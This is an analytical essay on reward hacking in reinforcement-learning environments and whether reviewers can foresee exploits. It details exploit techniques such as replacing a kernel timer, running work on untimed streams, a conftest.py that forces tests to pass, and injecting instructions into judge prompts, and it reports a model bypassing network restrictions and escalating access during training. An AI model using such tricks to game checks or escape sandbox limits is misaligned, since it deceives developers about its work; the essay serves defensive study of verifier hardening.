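# Whether human review can anticipate the exploits that optimization discovers

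## What a reviewer reads and what training searches

In reinforcement learning, a model acts, a program scores the result, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Developers of large language models use it for work a program can check, such as repairing software or solving mathematics problems. Its best-known weakness is reward hacking, in which the model earns the score without doing the task as intended. Writing in late 2025 about cheating on AI evaluations, the US standards agency NIST judges such cases by the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model understood that it was breaking a rule.

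Before training, reviewers can read a task and its scoring code to look for ways a model could cheat. Training then runs thousands of attempts against the same code. Researchers disagree about whether reviewers can anticipate the exploits that will turn up in those attempts, partly because they use "anticipate" to mean different things.

### How attempts become training

An environment is the task, files, tools and scoring code in which a model trains. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, report that it often comes as a Docker container, a sealed package of files and software that starts in the same state every time. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, is typical. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists four parts in each of its tasks: a written instruction, a container, a suite of tests,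 and a reference solution that shows one valid way to complete the task. The tests are the verifier, the part that decides the reward. In other environments, the verifier is a script that measures something or a second model that grades the work against a rubric.

The model in training is called the policy, and one complete attempt is a trajectory. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, describe a small and well-documented case. They trained a model to write GPU kernels, the short programs that do the arithmetic of neural networks on graphics processors. Their 180 training tasks came from KernelBench, a benchmark that supplies a working piece of code and asks for a faster kernel that computes the same thing. Each kernel received the score

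S = c × (0.3 + T_baseline / T_kernel)

where c is 1 if the output matches the reference on randomized inputs and 0 if it does not, and the fraction is the measured speedup. In the simplest version of their training the policy writes 16 kernels for a task. The procedure subtracts the average score of the 16 from each kernel's score and divides by their standard deviation. Kernels with a positive result become more likely, and kernels with a negative result become less likely.

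This procedure doesn't depend on how a kernel got its score. If 15 of 16 kernels fail, the one that scores ends up just under 4 standard deviations above the mean, whether its raw score was 1 or 1,000, and the update pushes the policy towards it. In early experiments by Baronio and colleagues, a weaker model copied the reference code instead of writing a kernel. They concluded that these hacked kernels were probably the only ones earning any reward, so training reinforced them disproportionately. A stronger starting model and stricter format checks reduced the problem.

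The number of kernels matters too. Their final run scored about 20,000 kernels over 40 steps, with 8 tasks per batch, 16 trajectories per task and 4 rounds of revision per trajectory. That is a small run. *CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained on 6,000 kernel tasks and allowed the policy up to 200 turns on each.

### A clock that the timed code can change

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, use the timing of kernels to explain what a hackable verifier is. The KernelBench verifier compiles the submitted kernel, checks the shape of its output, compares the numbers with the reference output, and measures how long the kernel takes. Reduced to its outline, the timing part looks like this:

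```
start   = time.perf_counter()
run(candidate, inputs)
elapsed = time.perf_counter() - start
speedup = reference_time / elapsed
```

A reviewer who asks whether these lines measure elapsed time correctly will answer yes, because nothing in them shows that the clock can be replaced. In Python, `time.perf_counter` is an ordinary attribute, so any code running in the same process can put another function in its place. If a submission substitutes a function that always returns zero, the elapsed time is zero and the reported speedup is infinite, however slow the kernel is. A reviewer who asks what the submitted code can change is much more likely to notice this. That question is about the trust boundary, the line between what the policy can alter and what the verifier relies on. Here the verifier relies on a clock that the policy can alter.

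The policy does not need to read any of this. In the setting that Zhong and colleagues want to defend, it sees the instruction and the working files but never the verifier's source. Each attempt gives it a score. In an example with 16 attempts scored by the Kevin formula, ten fail and score 0, five are correct kernels that run at baseline speed and score 1.3, and one tampers with the clock, reports a hundredfold speedup and scores 100.3. After normalization, the tampered kernel scores about +3.9 and the five correct kernels score about −0.2, barely above the failures, so the update makes correct work less likely.

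Policies find openings of this kind in real training. KernelBench recorded its timing events on the GPU's main stream, which is one of several queues of work that a program can open. During the training described in *CUDA-L1* (2025), the policy learned to create extra streams and run the computation there, where the timer was intact but did not register it. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) lists replacing the timing function among the exploits of agents set to optimize kernels. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, found timer manipulation in live kernel competitions whose evaluation code was public.

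Training can reward a policy only for things it sometimes does, so the search isn't exhaustive, but those things can be very rare. If one attempt in 10,000 contained an exploit, and attempts were independent, 20,000 attempts would have about an 86 percent chance of including it at least once, compared with 0.5 percent for 50 attempts. And because every KernelBench task uses the same evaluation harness, as Zhong and colleagues point out, a trick with the clock that works on one task works on all of them.

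### Reading, routine checks and attacks

Static review means reading an environment's code, data and instructions for flaws without running a policy in it. The task's author does some of this, a second person may do more, and increasingly a language model reads the code as well. In *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, Bercovich (2026) describes how he reviews tasks, drawing on over a year of contributing to Terminal Bench and reviewing for it. He compares the instruction with the tests to see whether a solution that follows the instruction is guaranteed to pass. He checks whether the reference solution relies on knowledge the instruction didn't give, and which files the agent can reach. The agent can generally access whatever the container's build file generates or copies in, but the tests folder is added only just before the tests run.

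How much review a task gets depends partly on money. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual price of a task at $200 to $2,000, and $200 doesn't buy many hours of a second expert's time. What the review catches also depends on what the reviewers look for. For SOL-ExecBench, human experts and a language model checked that each problem was well-formed, captured the intended computation and had a correct reference implementation. A problem can pass all three of these correctness checks and still be easy to cheat. The benchmark's builders then ran an optimizing agent against every candidate problem, and it exposed ambiguities in some of them that allowed high speedups without a faster kernel. Knowing that people reviewed an environment is therefore of little use without knowing whether they looked for exploits.

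Some routine checks run code but are not attacks. *TerminalWorld* (2026) describes two: the reference solution must pass every test, and a trial that does nothing must fail them. Both are easy to run and worth having, but a harness with the replaceable clock would pass them, because neither the reference solution nor a trial that does nothing replaces the clock.

An attacker is a person or model told to find exploits. Bercovich recommends running a "please hack" version of each task before release and analysing the trajectories. Zhong and colleagues automate this process with one model that attacks, a second that patches the verifier, and a third that confirms that honest solutions still pass. A successful attack produces a trajectory that earned the reward, whereas reading alone produces only an argument that an exploit should exist, which may be wrong. Someone still has to check that the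 trajectory was not an honest solution. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of deliberate attempts that earn the reward through an exploit.

A failed attack is harder to interpret than a successful one. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, attacked the same 49 software tasks with two models and found 22.4 percent of the tasks hackable with the weaker model and 57.8 percent with the stronger. He concludes that a hackability rate depends on both the tests and the attacker. An attacker is also told to cheat, unlike a policy in training, but it typically makes a few dozen attempts, and no weight update builds on its partial successes.

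Reading and attacking are harder to distinguish when the attacker has the verifier's source code. Zhong and colleagues gave their attacking model read-only access to this code so that it could study a check and then try to defeat it. This counts as an attack here because the outcome depends on execution.

### What "anticipate" can mean

If a reviewer read the four lines of timing code before training, the most demanding thing one could ask of her would be to name the exact exploit, in this case that a submission will replace `time.perf_counter` with a function that returns zero. If she predicted this, she would still have missed the extra streams and, in a harness that used a different timing function, the replacement of that function.

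She might instead name the class of flaw and where it occurs in the code. Here, the timing lines run in the same process as the submission, so the submission can tamper with the measurement. This claim is less specific but more useful, because it covers many exploits she has not imagined and shows the author which code to fix. Lists of flaw classes exist for this purpose. Rajan mentions an audit called BenchJack that sorted 219 flaws in ten benchmarks into eight classes. It is arguable whether the extra streams belong to the class she named, since they avoid being timed without altering the clock. Any count of foreseen exploits will depend on how broadly the person counting defines the classes.

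Finally, she might close the opening without knowing any exploit. Zhong and colleagues suggest moving the timing into a separate process that the agent cannot modify. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) describes such a design, with the timing and accuracy checks in processes that the generated kernel cannot reach. *CANN Bench* (2026) states the general principle that the measurement path must remain under the evaluator's control. A designer can follow this principle without having heard of monkey-patching, which means replacing a function while a program runs.

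Not every defence goes this far. SOL-ExecBench compares the memory addresses of critical timing functions before and after a submission runs, so it protects only the functions that someone thought to list. Dai and colleagues use file permissions to stop a policy from editing their correctness and profiling scripts on disk, but these permissions do not by themselves protect a function already loaded into memory. Their reward takes only the values −1, 1, 2 and 3, and the top value requires a kernel more than 5 percent faster than both baselines. A policy that stopped the timer would therefore earn 3 instead of infinity, but that is still the highest reward available.

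A related safeguard catches false results without closing the loopholes that produce them. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* recommends comparing reported times with what the hardware can do. Multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices in 16-bit precision takes about 137 billion operations, and an Nvidia H100 performs at most about 990 trillion a second, so any reported time under 0.138 milliseconds is wrong. This test catches the clock that reports zero, but it might well miss one that runs at half speed.

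A reviewer's finding is a prediction only if it is recorded before the training run or the attack. Saying afterwards that the flaw was obvious is hindsight, even when it is true. Zhong and colleagues give an example from a task on three-dimensional average pooling. Reported speedup is the reference time divided by the submission's time, so a cheat can raise it by slowing the reference or by lowering the submission's measured time. One attacker with access to the verifier's source located the reference model in memory and made it do useless work before each timed call, which produced a reported speedup of 93,862 times. Zhong and colleagues remark that an attacker without the source could in principle have reached the idea from the speedup formula alone. The idea looks obvious once stated, but attackers without the source did not find it in 49 attempts.

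The forty-nine failures show that an idea seeming obvious once it is known is weak evidence that someone would have foreseen it. They do not show that the idea was unforeseeable, because they are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6 percent per attempt, and the attackers were models, not experienced reviewers. A small exercise in Rajan's audit shows how to get better evidence. He labelled 20 test-passing software patches by reading them, then ran programs that compared their behaviour with the reference solution. His labels agreed with the results on all 20 about which patches behaved like the reference. Finished patches are easier to judge than an environment that no policy has yet exploited. The same procedure would work for environments, provided that someone also counted the false alarms, since a reviewer could predict every exploit by flagging every line.

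There are three competing positions. The first is that review is necessary but will always leave exploits for training to find; the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab writes of KernelBench that "even when we patch known exploits, new ones emerge". The second is that most known exploits were common bugs that a competent reader could have foreseen, and Bercovich calls reward-hackable environments and other frequent failures "predictable consequences" of writing benchmark tasks as if they were prompts. The third, which the CANN Bench principle could summarize, is that a reviewer should focus on removing openings and need not predict what a policy would have done with them.

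## The case that review must leave exploits unfound

The case against relying on review starts with the fact that, to certify an environment, a reviewer has to rule out every way of earning the reward without doing the task, while the policy needs to find only one. The policy also gets a very large number of attempts, and training can reinforce even a single success. Most of the mathematics behind this view is sound, but it is harder to tell how much of it applies to a particular environment and policy.

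### How many attempts it takes

Suppose every attempt has the same probability p of containing a working exploit, and attempts are independent. One attempt misses with probability 1 − p, and N attempts all miss with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability of at least one hit is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

If an exploit appears in each attempt with a small, independent probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in N attempts is very close to 1 − e^(−pN), which depends only on pN, the expected number of appearances. If p is one in 10,000, a person who reads 100 transcripts has about a 1 percent chance of seeing the exploit. A training run of 100,000 attempts should contain ten examples, and the chance that it contains none is about one in 22,000. Finding no exploit in 100 transcripts rules out only rates above about 3 percent at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000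 would require about 30,000 clean transcripts.

One in 10,000 happens to match a measured rate. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's testing, describes a search through several hundred thousand transcripts from across the model's reinforcement learning. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, summarized the transcripts and scored the summaries for surprising or concerning behaviour, and researchers reviewed the results. They found that Mythos Preview occasionally got around its training environment's network restrictions and downloaded data that let it shortcut the task. It also escalated its access when something blocked it, for instance by reaching a command line from a restricted graphical interface or by recovering information hidden by the task. The last two columns below apply the formula to the reported rates.

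| Behaviour in training | Share of episodes | Chance of seeing it in 100 transcripts | Expected cases in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful network bypass | 0.01% | 1% | 10 |
| Attempted network bypass | 0.05% | 5% | 50 |
| Access escalation | 0.2% | 18% | 200 |

These rates are averages over all episodes, including many in which internet access would not have helped, and they count only what the summarizing model flagged. They also measure how often the policy did something unprompted, not how hard that behavior is to find. The bypass technique matched one that Anthropic had separately elicited by having an investigator model ask Mythos Preview directly for a way around the restrictions. Someone who asked the right question could learn of a technique that a reader of 100 random transcripts would miss 99 times in 100.

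The N in the formula counts only the attempts in which the exploit was available. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a run of 10,400 steps with 512 attempts per step, or about 5.3 million attempts. But the run went through its questions only 1.6 times, with 16 attempts at each question per pass, so the average question got about 26 attempts. An exploit that turns up once in every 10,000 attempts where it is available would have appeared more than 500 times if it worked on every question, but would have had only a 0.3 percent chance of appearing if it worked on just one.

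Coding agents train on fewer tasks. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the service that supplies sandboxes (isolated working environments) for training at Amazon. In two weeks the service created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 runs, or about 26,000 per run, and each run used between 24 and 88 task images. An attempt normally takes one sandbox for the work and another for grading, which suggests around 13,000 attempts per run and a few hundred per task. If an attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of finding an exploit, a run like this would have a 73 percent chance of finding one in code that all the tasks share, but only a 1.5 to 5 percent chance of finding one in a single task. A reviewer with limited time should therefore check the shared code first.

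The formula also shows that an incomplete review can leave the chance of at least one hit almost unchanged. Suppose an environment has ten openings, each of which the policy would hit once in 10,000 attempts, and the reviewer closes nine. Over 100,000 attempts, the expected number of hits falls from 100 to 10, but the chance of at least one stays above 99.99 percent. To get that chance below 5 percent, the openings she missed would need a combined hit rate below about one in two million. Closing the nine is still worth doing, since a policy that hits exploits less often has more time to learn the task as intended, but it doesn't ensure that no exploit will turn up.

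The policy's search is also limited. An exploit that needs a long chain of unlikely actions might have a p of one in a trillion, and then even 5.3 million attempts have only about a one in 190,000 chance of finding it. Some evidence suggests that training mostly builds on what the policy already tends to try. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) attributes the gains from its training method primarily to what it calls search compression, with only a small expansion of capacity. This means the trained model mostly found in one attempt what the original model could have found in several.

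But p can rise during training. Consider an exploit with two steps, each of which the policy takes once in 1,000 attempts. If only the complete exploit earns reward, p is one in a million, and 20,000 attempts have a 2 percent chance of containing it. If the first step alone earns a little reward, training makes that step common, and the full exploit then occurs about once in 1,000 attempts. A reviewer can sometimes see from the scoring code that partial progress earns reward, but she can't read p from the code, because p depends on the policy. The arithmetic therefore supports the claim that training will almost certainly hit an opening if the policy has even a small tendency to use it and the same opening exists across enough tasks.

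### Why a rare exploit need not stay rare

Ten hits in 100,000 attempts would hardly matter if they stayed at ten. They may not, because of how training weights them. DeepSeek trained its model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which normalizes scores within a group of attempts in the same way as the kernel training of Baronio and colleagues. The normalized score is called the advantage:

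A = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Take 16 attempts at one task, of which 15 are honest failures that score 0 and one is an exploit that scores 1.

```
mean                       = 1/16                   = 0.0625
standard deviation         = sqrt(1/16 × 15/16)     ≈ 0.242
advantage of the exploit   = (1 − 0.0625) / 0.242   ≈ +3.87
advantage of each failure  = (0 − 0.0625) / 0.242   ≈ −0.26
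```

The exploit's advantage is exactly √15. The formula in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) gives 3.75 because its standard deviation divides by 15 instead of 16. When scores are 0 or 1, the advantage of a success depends only on p̂, the proportion of the group that succeeded. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives it as √((1 − p̂)/p̂) and shows that the successes together always carry as much weight as the failures together, so here the one exploit carries as much weight as the fifteen failures combined.

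Rare successes get the most weight under this rule. If 8 of the 16 attempts succeed, each has an advantage of 1, about a quarter of what a lone success gets. The extra weight is useful when the lone success is a real solution to a hard problem. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, object that a lucky guess gets the same treatment. They propose giving every success the same weight, however rare. With a small model, average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks was 36.6 percent under their method and 34.2 percent under GRPO. A change like this would reduce the extra weight a rare exploit gets, but the exploit would still count as a success.

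On an impossible task the problem is worse. No honest attempt can score, so most groups consist of 16 zeros. Every attempt then equals the group mean, and the policy learns nothing from the group. Such groups are also common in ordinary training. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* reports a run with groups of four in which 69 percent of the logged groups produced no gradient. An impossible task produces no gradient until some attempt contains an exploit. That attempt is then the only one with a positive advantage, so exploits are the only behaviour the task ever reinforces.

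How soon this happens depends on p, which varies widely between tasks. If p is one in 10,000, about one in 625 groups of 16 contains an exploit. Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview on impossible coding tasks that it had built separately from the model's training environments. According to *Reward Hacking*, a web page that summarizes the system card, the model hacked 37.5 percent of the time on these tasks, and 20 percent of the time when a prompt discouraged hacking. At either rate, nearly every group of 16 would contain an exploit. But anyone who read ten attempts at such a task would probably notice the problem.

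A solvable task gives the exploit competition. If a group has eight honest solutions and one exploit, all nine get an advantage of 0.88, and the exploit receives one ninth of the positive weight. Whether it then spreads depends on the policy. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out the condition for an idealized form of training, with a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones. Let q be the share of exploits among accepted responses. Let s_H, s_G and s_N be the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to make exploits, correct responses and rejected responses more likely. Then q grows exactly when

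(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The second term is never negative, and for given directions it grows with q, so it increases exploits more when they are already common. The first term can have either sign. It is positive when whatever makes correct responses more likely than rejected ones also favours exploits over correct responses.

In the simplest case, a policy chooses among three responses (one correct, one exploit and one failure) and can adjust the probability of each separately. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2q, so the exploit's share grows only if exploits already make up more than half of the accepted responses. An exploit that appears once in 10,000 attempts would lose ground to a correct solution that appears once in ten, but would gain on one that appears once in a million. A real network can't adjust its responses separately, and what it learns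 on one task affects others, so this threshold isn't a safe guide to practice. In Moya and colleagues' experiment with a language model, the verifier's reward rose while correctness fell. Still, the example shows that optimization doesn't always amplify exploits, and that the danger is greatest where correct solutions are rarest.

Careful environment builders can remove many impossible tasks without predicting any exploit. Yan and colleagues found that 15 of the 500 reference solutions in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, got different verdicts under different execution conditions. For 11 of them, the verdict changed when the sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic. If the known correct solution fails under training conditions, the task may well be impossible for the policy too, and a reviewer who only reads the code could easily miss this. Before training, Amazon runs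 the same two routine checks that *TerminalWorld* describes, but under the exact conditions of the job. The checks take 0.06 to 0.14 hours of sandbox time per task, and Amazon rejected two tasks because an empty solution passed.

These checks can't help with tasks that are possible but too hard for the policy. If the policy's chance of an honest solution is effectively zero, its groups look the same as they would on an impossible task, and an exploit gets the same 3.87. Developers want hard tasks in training because a policy learns little from easy ones. I think this is the strongest part of the amplification argument, since the danger comes from the task being too hard for the policy, not from a mistake that a reviewer could correct.

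Penalizing known exploits is not a complete remedy either. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) studies settings where trainers can detect only some exploits. When the researchers penalized the detectable exploits, the policies converged on a high rate of undetectable ones. The researchers chose settings with this property, so the result shows that this shift can happen, but not how often it does.

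### A shortage of information about what people want

Even a reviewer with unlimited time would have to decide, for each way of earning the reward, whether the task's author would accept it, and for many of them nobody has decided. For example, a kernel task might time only three matrix sizes, and a policy might write a kernel that is fast at those sizes and slow at all others. This is an exploit if the author wanted a general-purpose kernel, but excellent work if he wanted the best code for those three sizes. The reviewer can't tell from the verifier's code which he wanted, and he may not have thought about it.

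On this argument, reviewers lack information about what people want, and extra effort does little to make up for that. A second reader or a stronger judging model can apply the author's wishes more carefully, but neither can discover a wish that he never formed. Every attempt returns a score, so training can get more information about the verifier by using more computing power, but information about the author's wishes grows only when a person makes a judgement.

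Moya and colleagues prove a formal version of this. Two authors could use the same verifier even though one would be happy with everything it accepts and the other would regard some of it as cheating. Their training runs would produce the same prompts, responses, scores and updates, with the same probabilities. A monitor with access only to this record, however complete, therefore can't determine whether any exploits exist. Even given that some exist, it can't guarantee a correct label for any accepted response. An adjustment to training based only on the record also can't guarantee fewer exploits without losing correct responses, because a response that one author considers an exploit may be correct for the other.

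An audit, in which someone determines whether an accepted response is correct, supplies the missing information. Moya and colleagues used audits of some responses to correct training. In their experiments, including the one with a language model, this correction reduced exploits and increased correctness.

These results are less discouraging for human review than they may look, because they concern guarantees that must hold for every author who could conceivably have written the verifier. A reviewer already knows something about what the author wants, for example that nobody who asks for a fast kernel wants code that stops the timer. A language model that reviews code has learned much of the same from its training data. Moya and colleagues rule out judging the verifier by its own scores, which is different from reading the code with the task's purpose in mind.

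Present practice is also far from this limit. When a policy breaks into an outside system to fetch an answer, or faces a task whose files somebody forgot to include, it is clear what the task's author wanted. People already had that information, and the verifier didn't use it. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix and remove environments that encourage misaligned behaviour. Fixing and removing environments is ordinary repair work, and developers can do a great deal of it before a lack of information stops them.

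Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue for a structural limit differently, using a model that economists developed for employment contracts. When an employer pays for only some aspects of a job, workers neglect the others. In Wang and Huang's version, the quality of work has N dimensions and the evaluation covers only K of them. They prove that an agent with limited resources, whose behaviour responds to the evaluation, puts too little effort into the dimensions that the evaluation leaves out.

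Their argument about tools is more specific. They assume that each tool adds at least one dimension of quality and that a fraction α of the pairs of tools adds another, so T tools give at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 dimensions. If α is 0.2, ten tools give 19 dimensions and a hundred tools give 1,090. An evaluator who checks one dimension per tool would cover 53 percent in the first case and 9 percent in the second. Coverage tends to zero as the number of tools grows, unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of that number.

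The conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. Wang and Huang assume that evaluation always leaves something out, which is plausible for an essay but much less so for a task with one numerical answer. They also define hacking broadly, as neglect of some dimension of quality. A policy that writes correct but badly commented code meets that definition, though few people would call it an exploit. They also give a method for predicting which dimensions an agent will neglect, which compares the weight the evaluation gives each dimension with the weight people give it. A reviewer can make this comparison before training, though only for dimensions she has thought of. So even if some distortion is inevitable, reviewers may be able to foresee its direction.

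### Hackable in principle

The best-known theoretical result on the subject is older than most of the training methods above. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, distinguish the true reward, which measures what people want, from the proxy, which is what training optimizes. The two are hackable if there are policies A and B such that

J_proxy(A) > J_proxy(B) and J_true(A) < J_true(B)

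where J is the average total reward that a policy earns. In words, moving from B to A looks like an improvement and makes things worse. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to its owner. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic. A robot that cleans only the attic gets a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while a robot that cleans only the other two rooms gets a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. The proxy ranks the worse policy higher, so it is hackable. Now suppose the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom at 1 each but still ignores the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, the proxy and the true reward never rank two policies in opposite orders, so this proxy is unhackable even though it is incomplete.

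The incomplete proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random, even though neither reward function changes. Suppose one robot always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90 percent of the time. The proxy reward is higher for the first robot (1 versus 0.9), but the true reward is higher for the second (1.9 versus 1).

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), two rewards are unhackable only if one is trivial or the two are equivalent. A trivial reward gives every policy the same value, and equivalent rewards rank all policies identically. A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so a reward acts like a direction in the space of those frequencies. Unless two nontrivial rewards point the same way, some small change in behaviour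 raises one and lowers the other, and that change is possible within the set of all stochastic policies. Restricting the set to policies that are close to optimal or close to deterministic doesn't rule it out.

For a finite set of policies, by contrast, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. The original proof relied on an unstated condition that the policies' action frequencies do not all lie on a single line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this condition explicitly.

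It isn't clear which result applies to a language model in training. A model samples its words at random and training shifts the probabilities by small amounts, which looks like the first case. But the first theorem requires a set of policies with room to vary in every direction, and a network with a few billion parameters can't vary its behaviour independently in each of the far more numerous situations it could meet. An actual training run also passes through a finite sequence of policies, one per update, as the finite result requires. That result still doesn't help the designer of an environment, because nobody knows the sequence in advance and the result guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists, which is no reason to think that the designer's verifier is one.

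More importantly, a hackable proxy may never be hacked. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Under their definition, a proxy is hackable if a bad pair of policies exists anywhere, regardless of how likely training is to move from one to the other or how much harm the move would do. Even pairs that no one would worry about count. They mention an agent that might solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. Its proxy reward would be low and its true reward high, which is enough to make the proxy hackable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) similarly argues that a score that compresses a complicated goal into one number can still put the outcomes of a particular task in the right order, and that trouble requires both an error in the score and an optimizer that can exploit it.

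So a proxy can be hackable in principle yet have no exploit that a given policy would reach in a given run. A reviewer can't conclude from the theorem that her environment is unsafe, but she also can't make it unhackable in the strict sense. Skalse and colleagues advise restricting the policies or limiting the optimization. DeepSeek limited the optimization in the second stage of training its R1 model. Its researchers found that long training against rewards based on human preferences could lead to reward hacking, so they used those rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. They couldn't bring p in the search formula to zero, but they kept N small.

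### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, a computer science result that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, seems to apply directly to code review. It concerns properties of what a program computes, not how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. "Accepts a submission that does not do the task" is such a property, once someone has defined exactly which submissions do the task.

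No algorithm can determine, for every verifier, whether it is exploitable. For any program P, one can write a verifier that runs P and, if P finishes, accepts every submission. This verifier is exploitable exactly when P finishes, because if P runs forever it accepts nothing. An algorithm that could always determine whether a verifier is exploitable could therefore always determine whether a program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. The result covers any mechanical review procedure, including a scanner, a checklist that leaves nothing to judgement, or a language model that reads code.

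The theorem rules out a universal reviewer, one that gives a correct yes or no for every verifier that anyone could write. It still allows proofs about particular verifiers. For example, a program that reads a submission as a plain number and accepts it if it equals a stored number is easy to analyse completely. The theorem also allows a tool that sometimes answers "don't know", or a reviewer who sends back any verifier too complicated for her to follow. Time limits weaken it further. If the verifier that runs P stops it after ten minutes, anyone can find out whether the verifier is exploitable by running P for ten minutes. Real training environments have time limits and finite memory, so the obstacle in practice is the number of cases to check, which may be astronomically large, rather than undecidability.

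A proof about a verifier has a different weakness, because it can't show that the verifier rewards what its author wanted. DeepSeek's rewards for mathematics came from rules that compare the model's final answer with a known one, and a careful programmer could prove such a comparison correct. Wang and colleagues found that in a set of about 7,400 training problems, 24 percent of the answers are whole numbers between −10 and 10. On those problems, a policy that picks one of the 21 numbers at random is right 4.8 percent of the time. In 16 attempts at one it can't solve, it has a 54 percent chance of at least one correct guess, and a lone correct guess gets an advantage of 3.87. The proof would not reveal that guessing is rewarded, because the comparison code has no bug. A reviewer who looked through the list of answers could predict it in a few minutes.

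## The case that most exploits were foreseeable

A reviewer can predict guessing from a list of small whole-number answers without knowing anything about the policy. She only has to ask whether someone could get the answer by luck, and she can ask that about any task. Optimists about review think that most known exploits are like this. They argue that even when the details of an exploit are surprising, it nearly always depends on one of a few ordinary defects, such as an answer file in the wrong folder or a grader that accepts whatever the submission prints. A careful reader with a checklist could find the defect without imagining the exploit.

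The incidents that NIST collected in late 2025 support this case fairly well. Models edited the tests or the scoring code that graded them. They also looked up benchmark answers online, and when the evaluation company Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15 percent. On SWE-bench Verified, agents searched a code repository's version history for later versions of the code. These exploits required only a writable file, an internet connection or a standard version-control command.

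### Eight classes of ordinary defect

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea most fully. It reviews reported cases of reward hacking, describes the root cause of each in the language of computer security, and derives eight classes of flaw. In one case, IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4 percent on SWE-bench, got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying the fix from the version history, months after users had publicly reported that loophole. The examples below come from benchmarks of software repair (SWE-bench Verified and FrontierSWE), network management (NetArena), web browsing (WebArena), machine-learning competitions (MLE-bench) and mixed tasks (AgentBench).

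| Flaw class | Example |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | SWE-bench Verified runs the submitted patch and the tests in one container, so the patch can interfere with the tests. |
| Answers shipped with the test | NetArena's public repository contains all 5,000 questions and answers for one of its applications. |
| Remote code execution | AgentBench passes the agent's answer to Python's `eval()`, which runs it as code. |
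| Prompt injection of a judging model | WebArena pastes the agent's answer straight into the judge's prompt, so the answer can include instructions to the judge. |
| Weak string matching | On many WebArena tasks, an answer that lists every whole number from 0 to 999 matches any small number. |
| Evaluation logic gaps | MLE-bench turns any error during scoring into an empty score, which later code does not treat as a failure. |
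| Trusting untrusted output | FrontierSWE reads the score from a file that the agent could have written. |
| Excessive permissions | AgentBench runs a container as root and gives it access to the host machine's Docker controls. |

Some of these defects take little skill to exploit. SWE-bench, for example, tests Python code with pytest, which automatically loads any file named `conftest.py`. Before grading, the benchmark restores the official test files but leaves new files alone. A patch that adds a nine-line `conftest.py` can therefore change every test result to "passed". The same nine lines work on all 500 tasks, and the agent doesn't have to read any of the bug reports.

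Wang and colleagues turned the classes into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions. A reviewer can answer most of them by reading, such as whether the evaluation code runs outside the agent's container, whether the grader ever executes text from the agent, and whether the judge's prompt separates the agent's words from the instructions. Others require a run, such as the routine trial in which the agent does nothing. For one item, the reviewer takes each input that the scorer reads and asks "what if the agent controlled this?" Asking this about KernelBench reveals that the agent can replace the clock.

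Wang and colleagues also built BenchJack, which uses a coding agent to carry out an audit of this kind. The agent maps how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks, looks for each of the eight classes, and then writes an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official entry point. The exploit may use only the information and actions available to a model during an evaluation.

BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and produced a working exploit for every benchmark. On nine of them, the exploit passed 90 to 100 percent of the tasks without solving any. The exception was AgentBench, where it passed 300 of 903 tasks, all in the database section. Most of the 219 flaws affected a single task or every task in a benchmark, and those that affected every task caused most of the damage.

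The audit's best evidence for the optimists is the distribution of these major flaws. Six benchmarks had isolation failure or trust in untrusted output among their major flaws, and the other four shipped their answers or executed text from the agent. A reviewer asking four questions instead of 30 could therefore have found a major flaw in each of the ten benchmarks. Many of these flaws were also in code shared by all of a benchmark's tasks, which a reviewer has to read only once.

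### What a search for patterns finds

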